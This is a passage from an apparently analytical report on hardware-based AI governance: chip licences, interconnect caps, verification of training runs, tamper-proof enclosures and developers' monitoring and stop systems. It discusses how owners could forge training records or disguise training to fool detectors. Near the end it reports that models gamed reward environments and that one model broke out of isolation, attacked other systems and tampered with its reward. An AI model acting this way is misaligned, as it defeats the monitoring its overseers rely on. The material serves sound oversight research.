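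The blocks also have to send out their random numbers. Petrie estimates this data at about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 numbers of 16 bytes each come to 160 kilobytes per chip, or 4.6 gigabytes for a cluster of 29,000 chips. Operators of isolated data centres may object, since a stream of random-looking data would be a good place to hide stolen weights.

An attacker trying to unlock a chip would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. The common ion-beam tools for editing circuits are too coarse for the most advanced chips, and each chip would need thousands of edits. Petrie aims to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Having many blocks on each chip isn't enough, because identical blocks share any design flaw, and an attack that defeats one will defeat them all. Petrie would therefore mix several designs on the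 same chip, including some that use no cryptography. The scheme is still only a design, and Ansari lists hardware off-switches among the mechanisms that have no working prototype.

### Limits on connections between chips

A limit on connections between chips is meant to prevent large training runs, whose chips have to exchange data constantly, without affecting small jobs. O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs. In a fixed pod, a group of chips can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. With an adjustable cap, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of every chip it connects to, and refuses further connections once it reaches a limit that only an authority such as a regulator can change. The fixed pod is less flexible because chips in large clusters fail regularly, and its operator couldn't simply plug in a replacement.

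One proposal, which Ansari traces to a request for comment by the Bureau of Industry and Security, would restrict communication outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte a second. Its effect depends on whether the limit applies to a pod or to each chip. For example, chips training a model with 400 billion weights have to share 800 gigabytes of adjustments after each three-second batch. If the limit applies to the whole pod, the exchange takes 800 seconds and training is impractical. If it applies to each chip and the pod has 256 of them, each chip sends 3.1 gigabytes, which takes about three seconds. The run would take roughly twice as long, which a determined developer could tolerate.

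Training methods that need less communication weaken even the stricter version. If each pod trains alone for 500 batches, or 25 minutes, before combining its results with the others, an 800-second exchange makes the run about 50% longer. Compressing the adjustments to a quarter of their size reduces the delay to 13%. These figures assume that the model learns as well from occasional exchanges as from constant ones, which isn't guaranteed at this size. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The model in the example is 40 times larger, but he notes that the methods are advancing rapidly. He found no analysis of what limit would stop frontier training while still permitting legitimate scientific computing.

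A connection limit may also be easier to defeat than a licence. Someone who wants to use 1,000 unlicensed chips has to break the lock on every one, but O'Gara and colleagues note that a few compromised devices might be enough to pass the adjustments between supposedly separate clusters. They expect decentralised training to do less damage to licensing, because every chip still needs its own licence wherever it is.

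### Approval by several parties

Whoever holds the signing key decides who may use the chips. The chips could require several signatures so that no single government or official has that power. Ansari compares this to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. In some proposals, the signers approve a particular training run before it starts. In others, they approve the licences that keep chips working. Approving a run is harder because an ordinary licence doesn't specify which program the chip may execute. Petrie suggests future work on licences that permit only specific weights or approved workloads.

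The number of signatures determines how easily someone could abuse the system and how easily someone could block it. With five governments, the choices are:

| Signatures required | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals that block approval |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 1 | 5 |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 |
| Four of five | 4 | 2 |
| All five | 5 | 1 |

If all five governments have to sign each licence, any one of them can veto the others' runs, including harmless ones. If three signatures are enough, three allies can approve any run they like and deny licences to the other two.

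According to Ansari, nobody has built a prototype. Basic questions are still open, such as who selects the signatories and what happens if one doesn't respond. If the chips treat no response as refusal, a computer failure at one government could hold up work in another country. If they treat it as consent, a government that objects has to respond in time to stop the work.

### Stolen keys, shared flaws and accidental shutdowns

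Someone who stole a regulator's signing key could issue unlimited licences, and a saboteur who destroyed every copy of it would permanently disable the chips that depended on it. Petrie's precautions include keeping backups in several places and requiring more than one signature. He also proposes using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would unlock only part of the stock.

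The security researcher Rohlf (2024) worries more about flaws in the chips. If every chip has the same programming error, an attacker who finds it can unlock all of them for little more than the cost of unlocking one. He argues that the cost of an attack should at least rise in proportion to the number of chips, as it would if the attacker had to extract a different key from each. Apple's iPhone protections have largely held up, but Rohlf expects anyone trying to get around export controls to spend far more than people do on breaking into phones.

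He also doubts that manufacturers could repair flaws easily, because the chips would be in an adversary's hands. CNAS sees licensing as part of the solution, since an owner who needs a new licence can be required to update the chip first. This works unless the flaw lets the owner bypass the licence check, in which case they don't need a new licence and can ignore the update.

Licensing could shut down honest owners' chips by accident. If the connection to the regulator failed, the chips would stop when their current licences ran out. Petrie proposes licences that last for days and backup channels, such as satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices. False alarms, in which a chip wrongly locks itself, are harder to plan for. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alarms could disrupt a large cluster. If each chip locked itself once in ten years, a cluster of 29,000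 would lose about eight chips a day, and each loss could interrupt the training run.

### Foreign control and back doors

In May 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Foster was planning a bill that would require the Commerce Department to write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing them from starting up without a proper export licence.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and claims by American experts that Nvidia's remote-shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors that would let anyone control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips had no kill switches either,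 and that governments should not require kill switches because hackers could exploit them.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) argues that licensing needs neither back doors (hidden means of access) nor secret monitoring. The owner would know about the licence and when it expires, and wouldn't have to give the regulator any code or data. CNAS has since contrasted two precedents, Apple's Secure Enclave and the Clipper chip, which America's National Security Agency developed. The Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, allows only legitimate system software to run while protecting the customer's privacy. The Clipper chip had a built-in way for officials to read private data.

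This distinction eases the worry about spying more than the worry about control. A Chinese company that depends on American licences can lose the use of its chips even if nothing about them is secret. It also cannot easily confirm that a chip contains only what the seller has disclosed. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique gives enough protection against tampering during design and manufacture.

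Friendly countries have reason to worry too. If a country's hospitals and banks came to rely on licensed chips, a foreign government could threaten to withhold the licences in a trade dispute. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement. Requiring several independent countries to agree before anyone could disable a chip would reduce the danger, but no one has worked out the details.

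A buyer might instead insist on a year's licences in advance. That would protect its hospitals from a sudden shutdown but leave the regulator unable to stop a dangerous training run for up to a year. A regulator could offer long licences for small groups of chips and short ones for clusters large enough to train a leading model. It would then have to prevent small groups from being joined into large clusters, which raises the same difficulties as limiting connections.

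### How long the hardware would take

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware version could be ready within a year, with a proof of concept after three months. It could run on chips already in use if they can reject unauthorised or outdated firmware, and Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 can. The firmware version would still be vulnerable to physical attack.

Hardened hardware takes longer. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop it, and Ansari cites an estimate that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. If the firms started in January 2027, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. FlexHEG is a proposed secure processor that would sit beside the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) states that the device should be deployable by 2027 to be most useful. That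 date is a design goal, so it doesn't contradict the longer estimates.

Rapid growth would make older chips less important. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, the chips in use today would supply less than 4% of the total in four years. They could still train dangerous models, since the 29,000 H100s in the earlier example are about one in 700 of the frontier chips that Epoch AI counted. O'Gara and colleagues add that manufacturers keep producing chips without these controls, so every year of delay enlarges the stock that a regulator can't switch off.

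A firmware update could bring some of that stock under control. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. A company that expects to buy more chips would probably comply, even if it cared little about the safety of its models. A smuggler could keep the old firmware, having no warranty to lose. Rohlf also points out that buyers who want to avoid the controls will choose any equally capable chip that lacks them.

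### What a licence could require of a careless developer

Under a licensing system meant only for export control, a careless developer with legally bought chips would routinely receive its licences. The regulator could change the developer's behaviour only by attaching safety conditions to those licences. CNAS suggests withholding licences from a user who refuses to take part in legally required verification. A regulator could also require a completed safety test, such as a test of whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

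It is hard to decide when to require a test, because before training there is no model to test, and after training the chips have already done the computation. If licences last about a week, the regulator could ask for tests of the partly trained model at intervals, perhaps at every fourth renewal. Delays would be expensive, since 29,000 idle chips cost about $1.4 million a day at $2 per chip-hour. Developers would therefore press for licences in advance, and a regulator with too few staff might readily agree.

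In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, each team cuts safety because that improves its chance of winning. The licence condition would at least reduce this incentive, because skipping a test no longer helps anyone win if every team's chips stop unless it has done the same test. A team could still gain time by doing the test badly.

A chip can check a signature but not the quality of a test, so the condition is only as reliable as whoever certifies the test. Petrie would not let chip manufacturers make licensing decisions, because they might approve too readily to avoid the bad publicity of refusals. A developer that certifies its own tests has an even clearer conflict of interest. A government testing institute or an accredited auditor would be more independent. The chip could require two signatures, one from the auditor to confirm the test and one from the regulator to grant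 the licence.

The auditor would need access to the model and evidence that it was the same model the chips were training. The auditor could fairly easily confirm that a developer had completed a test, but confirming that the model had passed would require an agreed standard for how much dangerous ability is too much. Somebody would have to set that standard before a licence could enforce it.

A badly chosen condition could also miss the danger. The hacking test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face might have satisfied a rule requiring a safety test. A condition about containing the agents would have been more relevant. The break-in began on 11 July, two weeks after the alert on 27 June, which was long enough for two weekly renewals. If each renewal had required OpenAI to report recent security alerts, someone outside the company could have asked why the test was still running. A rule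 that covered only unresolved alerts might have achieved nothing, because the on-call staff had already advised that the run could continue.

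## Proving what a training run did

A regulator that attaches safety conditions to a licence needs evidence that the developer has met them. It would want to know how much compute the training run used, what data went into it, and whether the developer ran the required tests on that model. The developer's files contain all this information, but they also contain the weights and training methods, which a competitor could use to copy the model, so even an honest developer has good reason to keep the files from an inspector.

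Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check a training run without the developer handing over the files. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The rules he has in mind could limit a run's total compute, exclude certain data, such as code for cyberattacks, or cap the model's score on a test of dangerous abilities. He assumes a developer that might break a rule, but only if it could still appear to comply. A government that didn't mind being caught could refuse the inspection.

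### Fingerprints and training records

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a portion of the weights and updates it after every batch of data. In Shavit's scheme, firmware interrupts each chip at random moments and copies its portion to the developer's own storage. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy, which is a kind of fingerprint, and stores the hash where the owner can't rewrite it. The timing must be random because a developer that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each copy.

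An inspector can't work out the weights from the hash. The hash still commits the developer to the weights the chip was holding, because the developer can't later find different weights that produce the same hash.

The developer also keeps a training record, which contains the settings, the data in the order the program used it, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals. For every fingerprint an inspector finds, the developer must supply a record that leads to the fingerprinted weights. At first it hands over only hashes of the record. The record itself goes to a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. There the two sides retrain short segments of the run and compare the results with the saved weights. They can also run agreed programs on the data and the finished model, so the inspector learns, without reading the files, whether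 the run followed the rules.

An inspector still has to visit the chips, because an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat the logging. The inspector confirms each chip's serial number, reads the stored fingerprints and looks for damage. Shavit argues that most hardware attacks leave marks that are nearly impossible to hide, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. To detect a forbidden run, the inspector needs to check only one of the chips used in it.

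### How many chips to inspect

Suppose that 1% of an owner's chips took part in a forbidden run. One chip picked at random has a 99% chance of being innocent, and 300 chips have a 0.99^300 chance of all being innocent, which is about 5%. The chance of finding at least one guilty chip is therefore

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If 1% of chips are used illicitly, 300 checks work about as well for a fleet of a million chips as for one of 30,000. But a run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger fleet, so finding it takes more checks. For example, 29,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. They would make up 29% of a fleet of 100,000 chips, and nine checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. They would make up only 0.14% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, and the same chance would take about 2,100 checks.

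This calculation assumes that the inspector has a complete list of the chips. If smuggled chips are missing from it, checking the other chips won't find them. It also assumes that the inspector picks at random and that every chip used in the run holds a fingerprint from it. In Shavit's example, a chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, so about 5% of the chips used for a month would have none from that month. That lowers the chance of detection only from 95% to 94%. With one fingerprint every 100 days, 74% of the chips would have none, and the chance would fall to 54%. Saving fingerprints more often can slow training, because the rest of the cluster may have to wait while one chip saves its memory.

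The fingerprint must also be incriminating. One that the chip saved before the run crossed a compute limit looks the same as one from a legal run. Shavit therefore calculates the chance of catching runs that use at least twice the limit, and suggests that a regulator could halve its limit to compensate. He estimated how many H100s an inspector would have to check each year for a 90% chance of catching a run within a month of its end:

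| Size of the run | Owner with 100,000 chips | Owner with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3, a model from 2020) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Several companies could also contribute a few chips each to one run, so an international inspector would have to treat the world's chips as a single fleet. For ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit calculated that catching runs of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector did 1,000 checks a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Doubling the fleet to 20 million chips would roughly double the number of inspectors needed.

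The scheme has a bigger problem than staffing. Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to detect whether a chip is training a model or doing other work, such as simulating the climate, so some chips would have to run without the logging. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the owner lets the inspector monitor.

### Proof-of-learning and forged records

The retraining step comes from proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to settle disputes over who had trained a model. A thief might have the finished weights but not the earlier versions. The real developer saves the weights every k batches. A judge picks some of these intervals, starts from the saved weights W_i, repeats the training on the recorded data and obtains new weights W′_{i+k}. The interval passes if

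‖W_{i+k} − W′_{i+k}‖ < ε

The left side is the distance between the weights the developer saved and the ones the judge obtained. The tolerance, ε, has to be above zero because small hardware-level differences make even identical runs produce different weights.

Checking only some intervals keeps the cost down. If a developer saved the weights every hour during a 100-day run on 29,000 chips, the record would have 2,400 intervals. Retraining 24 of them would take 696,000 chip-hours and cost about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, or 1% of the cost of the run. A trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips would need 29 days to do this. If the developer had faked a tenth of the intervals and retraining always exposed a fake, the judge would have a 92% chance of finding one. If the developer had faked only a hundredth, the chance would be 21%.

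Retraining doesn't always expose a fake, however. Shavit reports that later researchers constructed false records that passed the original test. A regulator also faces a stronger opponent than the judge does, because a dishonest developer can alter the true history of its model, while a thief has to invent one for somebody else's. The developer might also be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training.

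A developer could falsely present a long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting from random weights. Shavit would require developers to generate their starting weights with a known program and a short seed number, so that an inspector could regenerate them. He also suggests that the developer log a hash of its data and settings before training begins, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will fingerprint. Logging the data's hash in advance works poorly for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because much of the data doesn't exist until training is under way.

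Shavit considered these defences promising but unproven. He left open the problem of designing a check that takes little compute and is provably hard to fool. Until somebody solves it, inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, so that a forger would have to commit to a false record without knowing how the inspectors would examine it.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing, which is already on the market, can link a record more directly to what a machine ran. It isolates a program and its data from whoever operates the machine. Its main customers are companies that rent servers and don't want the cloud provider to read their data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a version that combines Intel processors with Nvidia's AI chips. At startup, the hardware signs an attestation of the software in the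 protected area. The AI chip releases the session keys only after the signatures pass inspection. The hardware then encrypts data travelling between the processor and the AI chips, and between AI chips in the same server.

That signature covers only the software present at the start. *Part II* of a study for ARIA, a British government research agency, describes how Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are extending the idea to training (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). In EQTY Lab's approach, a key created for the session also signs the code and data that the developer loads later. An auditor with complete logs can then confirm that this code processed this data on this machine. If the logs are too sensitive to share, a program in the protected area could check them and sign a certificate that states only the result.

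*AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a working system of this general kind for small jobs, though the training platform signs the records, rather than a secure chip. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and the settings. The platform trains the model and issues a signed list of hashes, which others can use to check that nobody has since changed the files. The prototype handles only classification and regression on tables and images, which are much simpler jobs than training a language model.

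A signed record of one run isn't evidence that the developer did nothing else. As Petrie and Aarne point out, the developer can still run other software without any of these protections. The inspector would need Shavit's random checks, or some other account of all the chips, to know whether this happened.

Asad and Grunseid measured the cost by running the same work on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, with the protection on and off:

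| Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Inference on one chip, with patched software | Under 1% |
| Inference on eight chips | About 3% |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |
| Inference with poorly configured software | 30–40% |

The researchers attribute the entire performance loss in training to encrypting the traffic between chips. At the same rate, a $139 million run would cost an extra $15 million to $21 million. A developer in a race would resist paying that unless its rivals had to pay it too. Both researchers work for the company Confidential.ai, so independent measurements would be useful. They also assumed that the security worked and measured only the performance loss.

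A run on 29,000 chips would need more than 3,600 of these servers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's early version worked only within a single server as of April 2025. The overhead for a cluster large enough to train a leading model is therefore uncertain.

Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on confidential-computing systems. These attacks matter more for governance than for the usual customer, because a developer that owns its chips has a motive to falsify the record and unlimited access to the hardware. Petrie and Aarne think confidential computing may still be secure enough for regulation within one country, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break its own machines. They are less confident about rival states.

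### A secure processor beside the chip

FlexHEG would add hardware that works for the regulator as well as the owner. Its "guarantee processor" checks what the AI chip is doing, and a secure enclosure protects both from physical tampering. In the strongest design, data and instructions can enter or leave the AI chip only through the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the guarantee processor on the network card that connects the chip to the rest of the cluster. Outside firms can already make replacement cards, and a card can read the AI chip's memory.

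Before a run begins, each guarantee processor receives a list of the chips that will work together. It creates an encryption key and sends it only to the approved partners, so chips outside the group can't read the traffic. The processors can therefore determine how large the cluster is. During training, they have access to the data going in and the weight adjustments passing between chips. The developer's software declares each calculation, and the guarantee processor repeats a small random sample of these calculations to check that the AI chip did them. The data can stay inside the protected system, which outputs a signed certificate stating, for example, that the run used less than 10^26 FLOP.

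Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting everything it exchanges with its own memory would take about 11%. Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce these figures.

Counting compute across a cluster is difficult because chips pass results back and forth. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single total and added whatever total arrived, B's total would be 3,000 and A's would then become 5,000, counting A's operations twice. Petrie and Aarne propose that each guarantee processor keep a separate count for every chip that could have contributed. The processor attaches this list to everything it sends, and the recipient keeps the higher count for each chip. A's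 list then has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A list for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips usually exchange.

The count would still be too low if a developer brought in the results of an earlier run and called them ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor vouch for outside data, or that the system delay its use. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP per run and the delay three months, a developer that started each run from the results of the last would need about 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP.

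The rules can change after the chips are installed, so outdated thresholds could be replaced. The guarantee processor accepts an update only if enough of the agreed parties have signed it. A major change could require more signatures than a minor one, and an update could change who must sign the next. Owners might fear that the signatories would later impose much harsher rules. The designers could promise them a minimum level of performance that no update can take away, but then repairing a security flaw in that minimum version would require the owner's cooperation.

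The enclosure has to detect an intruder before the intruder reaches the secrets. Its walls could contain a fine wire mesh whose electrical resistance changes if someone cuts it, and a battery could keep the sensors working when the power is off. If the device detected a break-in, it would erase its keys and any confidential data, so the intruder could neither read the weights nor sign false certificates. Another design derives the key from the physical properties of the enclosure, so that damaging the wall destroys the key.

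AI chips are unusually hard to enclose in a sealed box. One chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so the walls have to let air or liquid through without leaving a gap for tools. A technician replacing a failed part would also set off the alarm. One large enclosure for many chips is easier to design, but something inside is more likely to need repair, and a single successful break-in would expose all the chips.

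### Reporting a violation and preventing one

A version of FlexHEG that only reports can rely on a tamper-evident enclosure. The owner could break it open or decline to install new rules, but an inspector would notice the damage or the missing certificates. This suits an owner that wants to prove its good behaviour, much like the developer in Shavit's scheme.

A version that enforces the rules has to refuse forbidden work. Its hardest opponent is an owner that no longer cares about being caught, such as a government that has decided to leave an agreement. The enclosure would therefore have to disable the chip permanently before anyone could remove the rules. Petrie and Aarne suggest doing this with a surge of stored electricity, or a small amount of material that burns out the circuits. Updates would also have to be compulsory, so they propose licences that expire.

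A false alarm in a reporting system might bring an unnecessary inspection, but in an enforcing system it could destroy a chip worth $45,000. An owner that only wants to show it has followed the rules has little reason to accept that risk.

Petrie and Aarne think that attackers with a state's resources can probably break the best existing enclosures, and they can't estimate what it would cost per chip. When they wrote, only four devices held the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, but someone had broken an older IBM device of a similar kind. Engineers would also have to adapt the technology to the size and heat of AI chips.

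Their timetable is uncertain too. If engineers could easily fit the parts to existing hardware, deployment might take two to four years. Building them into the chip would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of the manufacturer's work until the new chips replaced the old ones in leading AI development. A prototype existed in April 2025, but it relied on power measurements from outside the chip. A year later, Ansari still classed on-chip compute metering as needing research and development, and found no published figure for how much a chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through a guarantee processor.

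### What recent prototypes can detect

With simpler instruments, an inspector could find out sooner whether a chip is training at all. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, published the systematic test on disguised training that Ansari had found missing. Once a second, they took nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Their dataset covered 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and did not measurably slow the chips, whereas a more detailed profiling tool adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time.

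Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier on 20 kinds of disguise, each time using a kind it had not been trained on. It averaged 92.2% accuracy, but fell below 90% on five kinds and to 43% on the hardest. These results assume that the owner can't falsify the readings, and ensuring that would require secure hardware.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) uses timing and memory measurements that don't depend on the chip's own counters and remain informative even if neither the chip nor its host computer is trustworthy. These measurements give statistical signs that a chip is busy, but they don't provide a record of a training run.

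Inspectors can also measure electricity with their own instruments. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply of one H200 GPU. He taught a program what permitted work looked like and had it flag everything else, rather than teaching it to recognise training. During a day of tests, the monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a cluster of 29,000 chips would produce about 3,300 false alarms an hour.

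The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the inspector forgets to record some of it, constant alarms make the mistake obvious. But the monitor can later miss hidden training if the owner secretly trains a model during the recording. Running known training as a check exposes some but not all of these failures. Kimpson tested the method on a small model of 168 million weights, and did not test it against an opponent who adjusted the disguise to defeat the monitor.

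*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's connections to the outside world. A device on each connection hashes everything that enters or leaves. The inspector receives only the hashes, but can later require the developer to submit the original data to a secure facility for checking. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Optical splitters let each side watch the other's equipment, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

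Cankaya and colleagues have tested the design only in a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second, more than 2,500 times as much. They expect proper hardware to close the gap. A harder problem is that a developer could hide information in a model's ordinary answers. They estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second in the worst case, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Repeating the computation exactly would expose answers altered in this way, and DeepSeek has published software that makes a large model's output reproducible.

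These devices at the edge of the data centre don't record the traffic between chips, so a forbidden run could still take place if its results stayed inside. The internal traffic would be more revealing because it includes the adjustments to the weights, but Cankaya and colleagues leave monitoring it to later work. Because verification has so many gaps, a treaty might need a fallback. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes keeping chips switched off where verification can't give enough assurance.

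### A proven test and a good test

Suppose that engineers solved these problems. A regulator could then establish several facts about a run, each of which would leave a further question for someone to judge:

| Claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The run used less than 10^26 FLOP | Counts from guarantee processors, or fingerprints and retrained segments | Whether a model of that size is dangerous |
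| The developer trained on this data | Hashes of the data and retrained segments | Whether the data is suitable, unless someone examines it |
| The developer ran a named test on this model | Signed hashes of the test software, the weights and the results | Whether it was a good test |

The calculation for inspecting chips also shows why a completed test may prove little. If a model gives dangerous help in reply to 1% of a certain kind of request, a test of 300 such requests has a 95% chance of revealing it. If the model does so once in a million requests, the chance falls to 0.03%. At that rate, a service that received 100 million of these requests a day would give dangerous help about 100 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble those that users will send. Testers can't ensure this by sampling at random, as inspectors can with a register of chips, because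 nobody has a list of everything people will ask a model.

The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. OpenAI switched off some safeguards for the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A developer that left them on might get a more reassuring score from the same test, with an equally valid signature. The signed record could include the settings, which an expert might object to, but the signature is not evidence that the settings were sensible.

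Proof that a test took place could still change how developers compete. Shavit points out that rivals who would all prefer to test more may be unable to confirm that the others are being equally careful. Verified records would let them check, and would make it easier to keep the kind of agreement that Armstrong and colleagues suggested for their racing teams. Each developer would still save time by choosing the quickest test that satisfied the rule, so the agreement would have to specify the test in detail, and somebody would have to revise it as models changed.

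## Safety checks in a developer's training and testing systems

A developer can run the right test, record it honestly and then carry on regardless of the result. A check matters only if some piece of work has to wait for it. There are four places in a developer's own systems where work can wait, and the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic described for them in 2026 are roughly these:

| When work waits | Evidence required | Who decides | What happens on failure |
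|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | A written safety argument, and checked training tasks | Senior managers for the run, reviewers for the tasks | The run doesn't start, or the faulty task stays out |
| During the run | Continuous monitoring of what the model does | Monitoring software, then staff on call | The run pauses, or restarts from earlier weights |
| Before the model gets tools or a network connection | Isolation that has survived attempts to escape, and a working monitor | The developer, along with any outside tester | The work stays paused or offline |
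| Before staff use the model | A safety review of the model and its safeguards | The developer's reviewers, sometimes under a board committee | The model stays in research |

### Safety cases before a run

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in particular circumstances. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries, where engineers have long had to write safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to both developing and releasing a model, and makes the developer responsible for explaining why it thinks the system is safe enough. A test report can give only the score, but a developer writing a safety case also has to explain why the score is a good reason to go ahead.

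A safety argument divides a large claim into smaller, checkable ones. A developer might claim that a training run won't harm outsiders because the model rarely tries to escape, the isolation would stop it if it did, and a monitor would catch it if the isolation failed. Suppose the model tries to escape in one run in ten, the isolation fails in 1% of those runs, and the monitor misses 5% of escapes. If the failures are independent, an unnoticed escape happens once in 20,000 runs. If the flaw that lets the model out also hides it from the monitor, it happens once in 1,000 runs. A reviewer should therefore examine the assumption of independence as closely as the individual tests.

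Anthropic has published sketches of such arguments and says a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages. The argument would ideally end with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, though Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. For now, these documents would be less than full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge in AI models in ways that make the safety argument harder than it is for aircraft or nuclear plants.

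The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for safer training. The developer would check that its training tasks don't reward cheating, and have partly trained models attack their isolation to find gaps in it. It would keep records of the agents' actions that nobody can edit afterwards. It would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block further progress if that rate reaches a set level. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply when staff or customers use the finished model.

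Several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist among them. The performance reviews of the managers in charge of the run would take the safety case into account. This is stronger than leaving the decision to on-call staff, as OpenAI did in June 2026. But everyone with a veto works for the company, which falls behind its competitors while a run is delayed.

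Anthropic also checks the tasks themselves. In April 2026 it froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks and software marks the results, for about a month. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use during the freeze and reinstated them only after repairs. Some were impossible to complete, and others allowed reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. Staff must now re-certify every repaired environment before it enters another run.

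To find out what happens without such checks, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its isolation, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison is good evidence that faulty tasks can cause dangerous behaviour. It is weaker evidence of how much danger remains when a tenth of the tasks are faulty, and nobody outside the company ran it. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings from its software as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

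### Alerts and automatic stops during a run

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that starts with detectors inside the model. They check its internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

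The September guidelines would make the pause automatic if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. That rule wouldn't have stopped the hacking test in June, because staff responded to the alert and let the test continue. The August rule might have stopped it, since it requires staff to show conclusively that nothing is wrong.

OpenAI has since built a central switch called Control Room. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, every research job has its own identifier, and the software running the model must get permission from Control Room before producing an answer. Control Room denies permission if someone has stopped the job. The software stores each permission briefly, so a stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request until it is working again. Any job in which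 a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety justification. The design resembles the chip licences that regulators might issue, except that the developer controls the permissions.

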